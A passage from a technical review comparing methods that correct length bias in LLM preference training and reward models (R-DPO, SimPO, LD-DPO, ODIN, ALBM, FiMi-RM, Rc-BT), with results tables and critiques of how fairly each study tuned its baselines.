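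LD-DPO's formula is also closer to R-DPO's than it looks. It changes the policy's log-probability, and if the reference policy's log-probability keeps its full sum, the longer answer gains a constant equal to β(1 − w) times the total surprisal of its extra tokens (their negative log-probability under the reference). With β at 0.1, w at 0.5 and an average surprisal of 1, that is 0.05 per extra token, the same as R-DPO's length term with α at 0.05. LD-DPO would then combine a length term with a partial discount on the extra tokens.

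Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average number of tokens.

| Liu and colleagues | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.7 / 266 | 7.6 / 198 | 7.3 / 246 | 8.8 / 259 | 10.4 / 208 |
| Llama-2-13B, chat | 25.5 / 487 | 26.3 / 461 | 26.4 / 471 | 26.1 / 484 | 28.2 / 449 |
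| Llama-3-8B, base | 12.6 / 235 | 12.2 / 155 | 10.0 / 194 | 14.6 / 200 | 16.8 / 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.2 / 393 | 41.1 / 318 | 39.1 / 374 | 40.8 / 368 | 44.0 / 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 10.2 / 204 | 8.8 / 168 | 12.1 / 181 | 10.9 / 187 | 12.1 / 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 35.6 / 437 | 38.9 / 365 | 35.1 / 430 | 37.1 / 399 | 40.9 / 356 |

LD-DPO shortened answers by 8% to 39% compared with DPO. R-DPO, a simple length penalty, shortened them by 5% to 34%, so it achieves most of the same shortening. At similar lengths, LD-DPO's win rate was 1.9 to 4.7 points higher than R-DPO's.

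Unequal tuning could explain part of that lead. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of w and kept the best for each model, but tried only one setting each for R-DPO (α = 0.05) and SimPO (β = 2.0, γ = 1.0). The standard error on this benchmark is about 1 to 1.4 points, so choosing the best of ten equally good runs with independent errors would add 1.5 to 2 points by chance. R-DPO's α was also high for the base models. Its MT-Bench scores were lower than DPO's on all three of them, by as much as 0.57 on Qwen2, and a smaller α might have avoided that loss.

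The best w was 0.3 for Llama-2 chat, 0.5 for Llama-3 instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 instruct, and somewhat lower for the base models. On Llama-3 instruct, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 made answers much shorter. Lowering it further changed their length little, and the scores dropped. The end of a longer answer therefore seems to contain information about quality that a full cut would discard.

Discounting the extra tokens only in chosen answers shortened Llama-3's answers by 41 tokens, and doing so only in rejected answers shortened them by 42. This does not fit the paper's claim that DPO's verbosity comes mainly from raising the probability of long chosen answers.

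### What a length term adds to normalization

The papers by Lu and Liu introduced neither R-DPO nor SimPO, so they provide an outside check on the SimPO paper's comparison of the two methods. All three groups trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate, R-DPO | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO | Length, R-DPO | Length, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 41.1 | 44.7 | 1,854 characters | 1,825 characters |
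| Lu and colleagues | 27.4 | 31.3 | 377 tokens | 375 tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | 41.1 | 39.1 | 318 tokens | 374 tokens |

SimPO led R-DPO by almost the same amount in Meng's and Lu's experiments, with answers of almost the same length. Its raw win rates were also higher, by 2.7 and 2.8 points. In Liu's experiments, R-DPO was ahead with shorter answers, and it beat SimPO on four of the six models overall.

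SimPO's learning rate may explain this reversal. With the stronger labels, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's length-controlled win rate on this model was 53.7 at a learning rate of 0.000001 but 44.6 at half that rate. Liu and colleagues used the lower rate, but their smaller batches gave the policy four times as many updates per pass, so the two setups are not directly comparable. Still, the 9-point difference between learning rates is larger than any gap between R-DPO and SimPO in the table. Neither Lu nor Liu searched over settings for the two losses, so a fair comparison would still require a rerun with equal tuning.

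R-DPO's effect on length also varies greatly. Meng's and Liu's experiments both started from the Llama-3 base model and used the same two training data sets, but R-DPO shortened answers by 4% in Meng's and 34% in Liu's. In tests of Rc-BT, a reward model corrected for length, R-DPO at its recommended settings lengthened answers. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found in *RainbowPO* that length-normalizing DPO shortened answers at every β they tried.

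SimPO differs from R-DPO in more than normalization, so the closest comparison is between R-DPO and DPO with normalization. On Mistral-Base, normalized DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.0, against 17.4 for R-DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, R-DPO scored higher, 27.3 against 21.7, although a poorly chosen β may have hurt normalized DPO there. On Tülu, Lu's averaged DPO scored 14.5 against 13.4 for R-DPO, with answers 13% longer. These results show no consistent gain in quality from a length term over normalization. The length term's advantage is that a developer can control length directly by raising α until the answers are short enough.

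Length normalization leaves in place the labels' preference for long answers. An added length term accounts for that preference, which is a reason to combine the two. The term would fit easily into existing losses. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of released models, describes preference losses that subtract a margin m from the gap between two length-normalized rewards. Setting m to −α(|y_w| − |y_l|) would add R-DPO's length term.

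Published combinations often use margins other than a per-token length penalty. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), for example, pairs length normalization with a margin for how strongly one answer is preferred. LD-DPO may come closest to a real combination, and it outscored both R-DPO and SimPO on all six of Liu's models. But a single weight, w, controls both its length term and its discount, so those results don't show how much of the benefit comes from combining the two and how much from better tuning.

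## Reward models with separate heads for quality and length

The length term in R-DPO accounts for part of each label, so the policy has less to learn from length. A reward model with a second output for length can work the same way. Training fits the two outputs jointly to the labels, and reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. ODIN is the best-known example, and its developers were among the few to compare a dedicated fix with a length penalty at several strengths.

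### How ODIN splits the reward

An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers h, its features, and a final linear layer turns those features into a score. *ODIN* replaces that layer with two linear heads that share the same features:

r_Q = W_Q h and r_L = W_L h.

The first loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the heads:

−log σ( [r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w)] − [r_Q(x,y_l) + r_L(x,y_l)] ).

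The sum is just (W_Q + W_L)h, a single linear score. This loss therefore can't separate length from quality, because moving weight from one head to the other leaves it unchanged. A second loss does the separating:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L).

Here L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's correlation with length is 1 and the quality head's is 0. Chen and colleagues compute the loss once for the chosen answers and once for the rejected ones.

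The third loss, |W_Q W_Lᵀ|, is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles. It encourages the network to store length and quality in different directions of h.

The orthogonality loss has a degenerate solution in which W_Q shrinks to zero. The loss is then zero, and the quality score becomes a constant, which cannot vary with length. Chen and colleagues prevent this with weight normalization, which writes each weight vector as a direction multiplied by a separate scale. With the scale held constant, the loss can fall only if the angle between the vectors changes.

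The total loss is

ranking loss + λ_L · (correlation loss on y_w + correlation loss on y_l) + λ_O · orthogonality loss,

with both λ_L and λ_O set to 1 after little tuning. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

### ODIN as a learned length penalty

ODIN is closer to a length penalty than its design suggests. If the length head correlates perfectly with length, it must have the form r_L = aL + c, where a is positive. Writing r for the sum of the two heads, the quality score is then

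r_Q = r − aL − c.

The constant c has no effect on the policy, so only a penalty with α = a remains. The quality score must also be uncorrelated with length, which requires a = Cov(r, L)/Var(L), the starting value for α given earlier. At the minimum of its correlation loss, ODIN therefore applies a standard length penalty to r, with α estimated from the data.

ODIN could still do better than a penalty on an ordinary reward model, for two reasons. First, training the heads together changes the features, so r is not the score an ordinary model would give. Second, the length head follows length only approximately in practice, and may also pick up other traits of long answers, such as stock phrases.

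Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a penalty removes only linear correlation with length. This has some support, because ODIN's quality score also lost its rank correlation with length, which the loss does not target directly. But they do not report the rank correlation of an ordinary reward after subtracting a well-chosen penalty, and that might have been close to zero too.

### What the quality head still rewards

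Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and two versions of ODIN on 22,065 OpenAssistant examples, starting from Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. They tried the same three learning rates for the ordinary model and ODIN and kept the most accurate result. The last row below is calculated from the two rows above it and the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer is longer (66%).

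| Chen and colleagues, OpenAssistant | Ordinary reward model | ODIN without orthogonality loss | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer (%) | 86.8 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer (%) | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer scores higher (%) | 78 | 74 | 73 |

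ODIN removed almost all of the correlation between reward and length but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It had much less effect on length bias within pairs. Its accuracy was still below chance when the rejected answer was longer, and it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, whereas the annotators chose the longer answer in 66%.

ODIN's way of measuring correlation can explain the mismatch. Each batch mixes answers to many different prompts, so the correlation across a batch can be near zero even if the reward model scores the longer answer to each prompt higher.

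### The trained policies

The policies also started from Vicuna-7B. Chen and colleagues trained them on 7,494 prompts with PPO and with ReMax, which needs no separate value network because it compares the reward of each sampled answer with that of the policy's greedy answer. ODIN led consistently on the length-quality front only at 210 tokens and above. Chen and colleagues suggest that shorter answers may be of poor quality, since the original model averaged 220 tokens.

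The orthogonality loss improved the policies further with both algorithms, even though it slightly lowered the reward model's accuracy. Singhal and colleagues got a similar result with balanced data on Stack, where a less accurate reward model produced a better policy.

In one published example, the prompt asked about a LaTeX command for table cells that span several rows. The ODIN policy gave a mostly correct explanation in 96 tokens. A ReMax policy trained on the ordinary reward used 285 tokens, said that the command centers a row of five items, and added a long sample table. Chen and colleagues selected the example, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

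On benchmarks of reasoning, reading, knowledge and truthfulness, ODIN policies scored higher than policies trained with the ordinary reward model in 10 of 12 comparisons matched for response length. The gaps were small, and the largest was about one point, on TruthfulQA.

### Was the penalty tuned as carefully?

Chen and colleagues compared ODIN with the penalty under matched training settings, compared it with a pool of all the baseline runs, and compared individual policies of equal length.

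The smaller number of penalty experiments did not put the penalty at a disadvantage in the matched comparison. Chen and colleagues kept only runs whose other settings matched, so each combination of settings could appear once for ODIN and several times for the penalty, once for each α. The penalty therefore had more chances to score high by luck, but it still scored lower than ODIN.

The shortage of computing power may have hurt the penalty in another way, since the combinations the researchers could run may not have included the best learning rate or β for a penalized reward.

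The range of α may also have been too narrow. The largest value, 0.001 per token, is much larger than the KL penalty, but it also has to offset the bias in the reward. The paper does not report the standard deviations of the rewards and lengths. If I guess 1 for the rewards and 150 tokens for the lengths, the starting formula gives an α of 0.003 at the measured correlation of 0.451. A reward standard deviation of about 1 is plausible because clipping rewards at 1 kept ReMax from learning effectively. If both guesses are roughly right, the strongest penalty removed only a third of the correlation.

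The PPO half of the matched comparison is weak evidence for a different reason. All the plotted results lie between 185 and 220 tokens, so even the policies trained on the ordinary reward wrote no more than the original model, which left little length exploitation to fix. Much of that range is also below 210 tokens, where Chen and colleagues begin to doubt the quality of the answers. The ReMax results are more informative because they run from 210 to 260 tokens.

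For each algorithm, Chen and colleagues pooled the runs on the ordinary reward with those that used reward clipping, a length penalty or both. This gave the baselines an advantage, because the pool covered more settings and used more computing power than the ODIN runs. ODIN's front was still higher, which is good evidence that ODIN beat everything they tried. But they may not have tried the best length penalty, because much of the extra search went into clipping and PPO settings.

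The last comparison used individual policies from the fronts, matching ODIN with policies trained with a length penalty at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO. Human raters preferred ODIN in all five cases. They were instructed to value brevity, whereas GPT-4 was prompted to consider the level of detail, so a shared preference for long answers is unlikely to explain why ODIN did well with both.

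Human raters preferred ODIN by the widest margin at 260 tokens. The control may also have been least well tuned there, because a policy that still writes 40 tokens more than the original model despite a penalty was probably trained with a weak one. The study was also small, and its size is unclear. Five comparisons on 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per prompt in each comparison, need at least 900 ratings, but eight raters with 90 samples each would supply 720.

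The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024 adds no penalty experiments to the February preprint, and the values of α and the reward model's results are the same. The wording changed in two places. The preprint says that ODIN "almost eliminates" the correlation with length, and the published abstract drops the "almost". The preprint also says that ODIN's advantage in the human study grows with length, while the published paper says only that it was greatest at 260 tokens.

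ODIN probably beat a moderately well-tuned penalty on one data set and one 7-billion-parameter model. It is unclear how much of its lead would remain after a wider search over α. Chen and colleagues also trained a DPO policy for comparison, but not one with a length-normalized likelihood.

### A small model that absorbs the bias

An earlier method uses two separate networks instead of two heads. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a 7-billion-parameter main reward model together with a 560-million-parameter "bias-only" model, and discarded the smaller model before PPO. The technique is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two models' predictions.

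For preference pairs, multiplying the two models' predictions amounts to adding their rewards. Suppose the main model scores the chosen answer d₁ higher than the rejected one, and the small model scores it d₂ higher. The main model then gives the chosen answer odds of e^(d₁) of winning, and the small model gives it odds of e^(d₂). Multiplying these odds gives e^(d₁+d₂), which corresponds to a probability of σ(d₁ + d₂). The negative log of this probability is the same ranking loss that ODIN applies to the sum of its heads.

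The small model affects what the main model learns by changing each pair's weight, σ(−d₁ − d₂). Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet, so d₁ is 0, and the small model gives the longer answer a lead of 2. The pair then has a weight of 0.12 if the longer answer won and 0.88 if the shorter one did. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that length does not explain.

Unlike ODIN, the product of experts has no loss term that mentions length. Shen and colleagues rely on the small model to pick up simple patterns. They give it a higher learning rate and add random noise to the representations of its input tokens, which blurs the words but not how many there are. (The text describes its learning rate as typically three times the main model's, but the listed values, 0.000008 and 0.000005, differ by a factor of only 1.6.)

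This indirect method removed less of the bias. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca.

The small, bias-only model may also learn more than bias. In a test with BLOOMZ models, it ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, against 67.5% for the main model. Always choosing the longer answer would get about 58% on data from the same source, so the bias-only model must have learned something besides length, and discarding that model may discard information about quality. In the table on model size, a bias-only model with 560 million parameters ranked 56.4% of pairs correctly, which is closer to what length alone could achieve. However, the main model in that row reached only 57.1%, and the paper does not explain why.

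After PPO, answers were shorter than with the ordinary reward model in all six combinations of model and data set. The lengths below are for the Anthropic dialogues and are probably in characters, since answers could not exceed 512 tokens.

| Shen and colleagues | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward | PPO, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
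| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The method prevented 50% to 70% of the growth in length across the six combinations. With Alpaca, human judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so 59.6% of the time. Against the model before PPO, the figures were 54.2% and 56.4%. Ordinary PPO may therefore have made the answers slightly worse, which would make it a weak baseline.

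Shen and colleagues also say that their policies earned higher rewards with shorter answers. This holds for most of their measurements with BLOOMZ. With LLaMA, all five reward models used for evaluation, including the two trained with the product of experts, gave the ordinary PPO policy the higher score on both data sets. Part of that difference may be a reward for longer answers.

The baselines were the supervised model, PPO with the ordinary reward, and PPO with only the bias-only model. None used a length penalty. A weak penalty could plausibly also have halved the growth in length, so the study doesn't show whether a second network is worth adding.

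### Restoring length where the prompt calls for it

ODIN discards the length head for every prompt, although some questions need long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep it and add a third head, p(x), that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count. The reward in their method, ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), is

r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + p(x) · r_L(x,y).

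If p(x) is 0, the reward is the same as ODIN's, and if p(x) is 1, it is the full sum. When the length head's output is close to aL + c, the third head in effect sets a separate bonus of a · p(x) per token for each prompt. This addresses a weakness of the plain penalty, which applies the same rate to every prompt.

Training uses ODIN's correlation and orthogonality losses, plus ranking losses on the combined reward and on each head separately. The length head therefore has to both predict preferences and correlate with length.

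Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, and compared ALBM with ODIN and with the length-balanced data of Singhal and colleagues. They call a pair "length-sensitive" if annotators preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they preferred the shorter one. The split depends only on that label, not on the kind of question as the names suggest, so the table uses plainer descriptions. It also converts the failure rates into accuracies. The last row is again calculated from the reported figures, which also imply that annotators chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs.

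| Bu and colleagues, WebGPT | Ordinary reward model | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 62.2 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Rank correlation with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer (%) | 81 | 56 | 55 | 70 |
| Accuracy when the chosen answer is shorter (%) | 36 | 63 | 61 | 53 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer scores higher (%) | 74 | 48 | 48 | 60 |

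ALBM scored the longer answer higher about as often as the annotators chose it. ODIN scored the longer answer higher in only 48% of pairs, so it overcorrected in this test. In its own paper, it still favored length too much. Its correlation with length was close to zero in both tests, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have missed both errors.

Bu and colleagues used Reddit questions on academia, cooking, baking and law to test whether the third head responds to the prompt. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the others, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's sensitivity to length varied by topic in roughly the same way as human ratings did. The ordinary model was consistently more sensitive and ODIN less so.

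The gain in accuracy is less consistent. ALBM was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on WebGPT and the Anthropic dialogues, but less accurate on Stack. It was also less accurate on WebGPT when the base model was Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B. ALBM was more accurate than ODIN in every case. ODIN's correction was also inconsistent. With Vicuna-13B, it lowered the correlation with length only from 0.27 to 0.23 and lost 4.6 points of accuracy.

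Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each one with the policy from the ordinary reward model.

| Bu and colleagues, after PPO | Average length (tokens) | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Ordinary reward model | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 | 41 | 31 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37 | 35 | 28 |

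ALBM won more often than it lost, with answers 13% shorter. But the test was probably small, since the results for the two groups of prompts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts in each. With 100 prompts, ALBM's lead of 9 points has a standard error of about 8. ODIN's deficit of 3 points could easily be due to chance, and its answers were 21% shorter than those they were compared with. Since the judge may favor long answers, this result does not contradict ODIN's lead at equal length.

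Bu and colleagues did not include a length penalty among their baselines either. They say that such penalties often make PPO less effective, citing experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The penalty failed on two of Singhal's three data sets, but in *ODIN* it raised the Pareto front. Bu and colleagues also used one learning rate for all the reward models, so ODIN had less tuning than in its own paper. A fair control for ALBM would be an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, first with one tuned α and then with a different α for each type of prompt. The second comparison would show whether ALBM's third head learns anything that a few hand-set penalties could not provide.

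Other retests of ODIN are no more decisive. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes one by Kim and colleagues (2026) with OpenLLaMA-3B, in which ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12.2, against 19.0 for the ordinary reward model. OpenLLaMA-3B scored 17.0 before reinforcement learning, so training with ODIN made it worse, possibly because the implementation failed. Zhao and colleagues also used ODIN as a baseline for their own corrected reward model, as did Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*.

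## Reward models corrected for length

ODIN and the length penalty both treat length bias as linear, so that each extra token changes the reward by the same amount. Other methods estimate how a reward model's score depends on length and then remove that dependence, either during the reward model's training or afterward.

### Fitting a curve to a finished reward model

Huang and colleagues treat the score as a sum of two parts,

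r(x,y) = r\*(x,y) + b(|y|),

where r\* is the score without length bias, b is a smooth function and |y| is the answer's length in characters. They assume that longer answers are neither better nor worse on average, so r\* has the same expected value at every length. The average score at each length then traces out b, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison of two answers.

They estimate the curve by locally weighted regression, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through a scatter plot:

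1. Pick an answer and find the fraction f of all scored answers that are closest to it in length. Let D be the distance to the farthest of them.
2. Give a neighbour at distance d the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, which falls from 1 at the same length to 0 at distance D.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length through the neighbours, using these weights, and take its height at the answer's own length.
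4. Repeat this for every answer. The heights together form the curve.
5. Reduce the weight of answers whose scores lie far from the curve and fit again. Three rounds of this stop a few extreme scores from bending the curve.
6. Subtract the curve from each answer's score.

Suppose a 1,200-character answer scores 4.0 and a 700-character answer to the same prompt scores 3.5. If the curve's values at those lengths are 3.1 and 2.2, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 0.9 and 1.3, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

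The method needs no labels and no retraining. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers are enough for it to help. It also adapts to the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores are ten times as large, the curve is ten times as high. A fixed penalty doesn't adapt, so the same α was too weak for some reward models and too strong for others.

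The correction's main weakness is its assumption about quality. If longer answers really are better on average, the curve includes the difference in quality, and the correction removes it. The curve also pools answers to all prompts, so it includes differences between prompts that have no effect on training. This may be why Fein and colleagues found that the correction left most of their reward models with a negative correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt.

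### Calibration against the fixed penalty

On RewardBench, the regression raised the scores of 33 reward models by 2.93 points on average, and the penalty of 0.001 per character raised them by a little over 2. Huang and colleagues tuned neither method to individual reward models. Both gains come partly from the benchmark, because the shorter answer is correct in 60% of its pairs and in 90% of one difficult subset. Subtracting 1.4 times the regression curve gave the best results, but this overcorrects for length, so shorter answers tend to get higher rewards.

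The regression reversed few rankings for reward models with little length bias and many for those with a lot. The penalty was less selective. The rank correlation between the strength of the bias and the share of reversed rankings was 0.84 for the regression and 0.50 for the penalty.

A combined version applies the penalty first and the regression second. It had the largest average gain, 3.11 points, which is puzzling because the penalty should make no difference. A local linear regression fits any added linear term exactly, so subtracting α|y| from every score also lowers the fitted curve by α|y| and leaves the distance between score and curve unchanged.

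Yet on AlpacaEval the combination did much worse than the regression alone. One measure tracks how much win rates shift when the tested models are asked for brief or detailed answers. With one reward model, it was 25.6% for the combination and 9.0% for the regression. Perhaps Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the original scores and then subtracted both the curve and the penalty, which would penalize length twice. That would help on RewardBench and hurt on AlpacaEval, but it would not explain why the combined scores had almost no correlation with length on RewardBench.

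In the test that ranked 184 language models, the regression's main advantage was avoiding the penalty's bad failure on one reward model, internlm2-7b-reward. That model's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's August 2024 ranking was 0.905 before correction, 0.882 with the regression and 0.641 with the penalty. For the other seven reward models, the average correlation rose from 0.883 to 0.897 with the regression and 0.895 with the penalty. The regression had a clearer lead on those seven in agreement with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking, at 0.942 against the penalty's 0.928.

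Huang and colleagues also trained DPO policies after removing only part of the curve, which allows a comparison at similar lengths. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average number of characters.

| Policy and reward model | Length before DPO | Fixed penalty | 80% of the curve removed | Whole curve removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 1,967 | 50.0 / 1,989 | 50.3 / 2,028 | 51.4 / 1,867 |
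| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 1,967 | 48.4 / 1,996 | 49.6 / 1,986 | 50.5 / 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 1,521 | 67.5 / 1,491 | 68.9 / 1,725 | 69.5 / 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 1,521 | 66.3 / 1,426 | 68.3 / 1,638 | 70.5 / 1,780 |

On Llama, the penalty and the 80% correction gave answers of nearly the same length, and the correction led by 0.3 and 1.2 points, which is within the noise. On Gemma the lead was larger, but the penalty was probably too strong, since it made the answers shorter than they were before DPO. A weaker penalty might have narrowed the gap. Individual runs also vary a good deal. With Gemma and FsfairX, for example, removing 40% of the curve gave longer answers than removing none of it (2,570 characters against 2,365).

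The two methods were also close on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The average score over the four combinations was 63.2 before DPO. After DPO, it was 58.9 with the original reward, 60.4 with the penalty and 60.7 with the full correction.

### Learning the shape during training

Zhao and colleagues build the correction into the reward model's training. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

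1. Train an ordinary reward model for about half of the steps, so that it acquires its usual length bias.
2. Freeze it and train a tiny second network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. This network receives the length as 32 sine and cosine values, which let it fit a curve. Its loss is −|ρ(r, r̂)|, where r̂ is its prediction and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch.
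3. Train the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, so that its scores stop following the prediction. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, because the bias changes shape as the reward model learns.

ODIN's loss pushes the correlation between reward and length toward zero, but a curved relation can remain. FiMi-RM's target is stricter. If the small network always found the best possible fit and the correlation still fell to zero, the average reward would be the same at every length. Like ODIN, though, FiMi-RM mixes prompts in each batch, so it can still miss a length bias among answers to the same prompt.

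All three corrections narrowed the gap in accuracy between pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two accuracies were 80.7% and 56.9% with the ordinary reward model, 79.8% and 59.0% with a length penalty, 78.6% and 59.5% with ODIN, and 73.6% and 65.7% with FiMi-RM. Overall accuracy was about 70% for all four.

Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-8 sampling and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The judge compared each answer with the supervised model's answer. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the average number of characters.

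| | Uncorrected | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3 / 638 | 69.2 / 620 | 71.4 / 512 | 72.6 / 543 |
| Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | 62.9 / 756 | 62.7 / 712 | 63.5 / 684 | 66.7 / 534 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 / 1,089 | 57.7 / 980 | 58.9 / 1,044 | 62.2 / 757 |
| DPO, Gemma2-9B | 57.4 / 1,135 | 57.8 / 1,077 | 58.0 / 905 | 59.5 / 773 |

FiMi-RM had the best score and the highest raw win rate in all four rows, even though its answers were the shortest in three of them. A judge's preference for long answers therefore can't explain its lead.

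The comparison with the penalty is much weaker evidence because the penalty was weak. It cut the number of characters by only 3% to 10%, while FiMi-RM cut it by 15% to 32%. Zhao and colleagues describe the penalty's coefficient as fixed, but they don't report its value or a search over other values.

The first row is a better test against ODIN, whose answers there were slightly shorter than FiMi-RM's. FiMi-RM led by 1.2 points with length control and 0.8 without it, but both leads are too small to be conclusive. ODIN shortened answers inconsistently, by 4% to 20%, and the paper doesn't describe a search over ODIN's loss weights.

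FiMi-RM also beat the uncorrected reward model in three further tests, none of which included ODIN or a length penalty. With GRPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.8 to 67.4, and answers shrank from 1,285 to 999 characters. With SimPO, the win rate rose from 53.7 to 55.0, and answers shrank from 711 to 549 characters. With reward models trained on a larger mix of eight preference data sets, the best-of-8 win rate rose from 62.0 to 66.6, although answers were only 2% shorter than with the uncorrected model. The correction must therefore have changed which answers the reward model picked in some way that average length doesn't capture.

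### Teaching the reward model to read length limits

Cai and colleagues train the reward model to recognize length instead of modelling the bias. They first tested how much ordinary reward models rely on the prompt by replacing every prompt in an OpenAssistant test set with the words "empty prompt". Six reward models still ranked 58% to 65% of the pairs correctly, about as many as with the real prompts. Always choosing the longer answer gets almost 60% on the same data.

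Their method, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT), adds comparisons of the same answer under two prompts, the original question and that question with a length limit. If the chosen answer has 150 words, they add a limit that it breaks, such as 100 words or less, and train the reward model to score the answer lower with the limit than without it. If the rejected answer has 200 words, they add a limit that it meets, such as 250 words or less, and train the model to score the answer higher with the limit. Other limits set a minimum length.

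Both sides of such a comparison contain the same answer, so a score based only on the answer's length gives a tie and cannot lower the loss. The reward model has to compare the answer with the length limit. Training needs both kinds of comparison, because with only one the model can learn that any length limit is bad, or that any limit is good. Accuracy with only one kind fell back to roughly that of an ordinary reward model.

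The original preference pairs remain in the training data, so the model can still learn the usual length bias from them. Cai and colleagues hope that a model trained to handle length explicitly will rely on it less elsewhere. To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in each test pair so that the rejected answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. Ordinary reward models ranked 54% to 61% of these pairs correctly, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the Rc-BT reward model (Rc-RM) 70% to 73%. Human volunteers who checked 200 pairs agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time.

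The same comparisons also work in a DPO loss, called Rc-DPO. The table gives the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the answer the model gave before preference training, followed by the average length in words. Ties do not count as wins, so a share below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the policy got worse.

| | Ordinary training | ODIN | R-DPO | Rc-BT |
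|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1.5B reward model | 38.3 / 671 | 41.6 / 343 | – | 44.1 / 308 |
| PPO, 7B reward model | 40.3 / 597 | 45.0 / 336 | – | 49.3 / 277 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B base | 33.5 / 517 | – | 40.4 / 583 | 45.4 / 208 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 28.4 / 261 | – | 34.2 / 235 | 44.6 / 228 |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B base | 46.3 / 436 | – | 49.1 / 466 | 58.1 / 202 |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 42.5 / 248 | – | 42.6 / 216 | 64.3 / 205 |

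These win rates are not controlled for length, and the judge's instructions list conciseness as a criterion, so shorter answers may score higher for being short. This matters most where the lengths differ a lot. The two instruct models give the fairest comparison because Rc-DPO's answers there were only 3% and 5% shorter than R-DPO's. Rc-DPO led by 10 and 22 points. The small difference in length is unlikely to explain gaps that large, but Rc-DPO also trained on about twice as many pairs.

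R-DPO controlled length poorly. At its recommended settings, it lengthened answers by 13% and 7% on the two base models and shortened them by 10% and 13% on the instruct models. A larger α might have reversed the growth, but the paper reports only one setting. Neither the PPO nor the DPO comparison includes a plain length penalty on the reward or a length-normalized likelihood, so the results don't show whether Rc-BT beats either of these simpler methods.

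Rc-BT trains models to follow length instructions, which no length penalty does. When the prompt set a maximum number of words, the Qwen base model trained with Rc-DPO kept to it 82% of the time and the Llama base model 95%, compared with 6% and 14% after ordinary DPO. Users can also ask for a long answer, whereas a penalty discourages long answers whatever the prompt says.

### Removing length from the features

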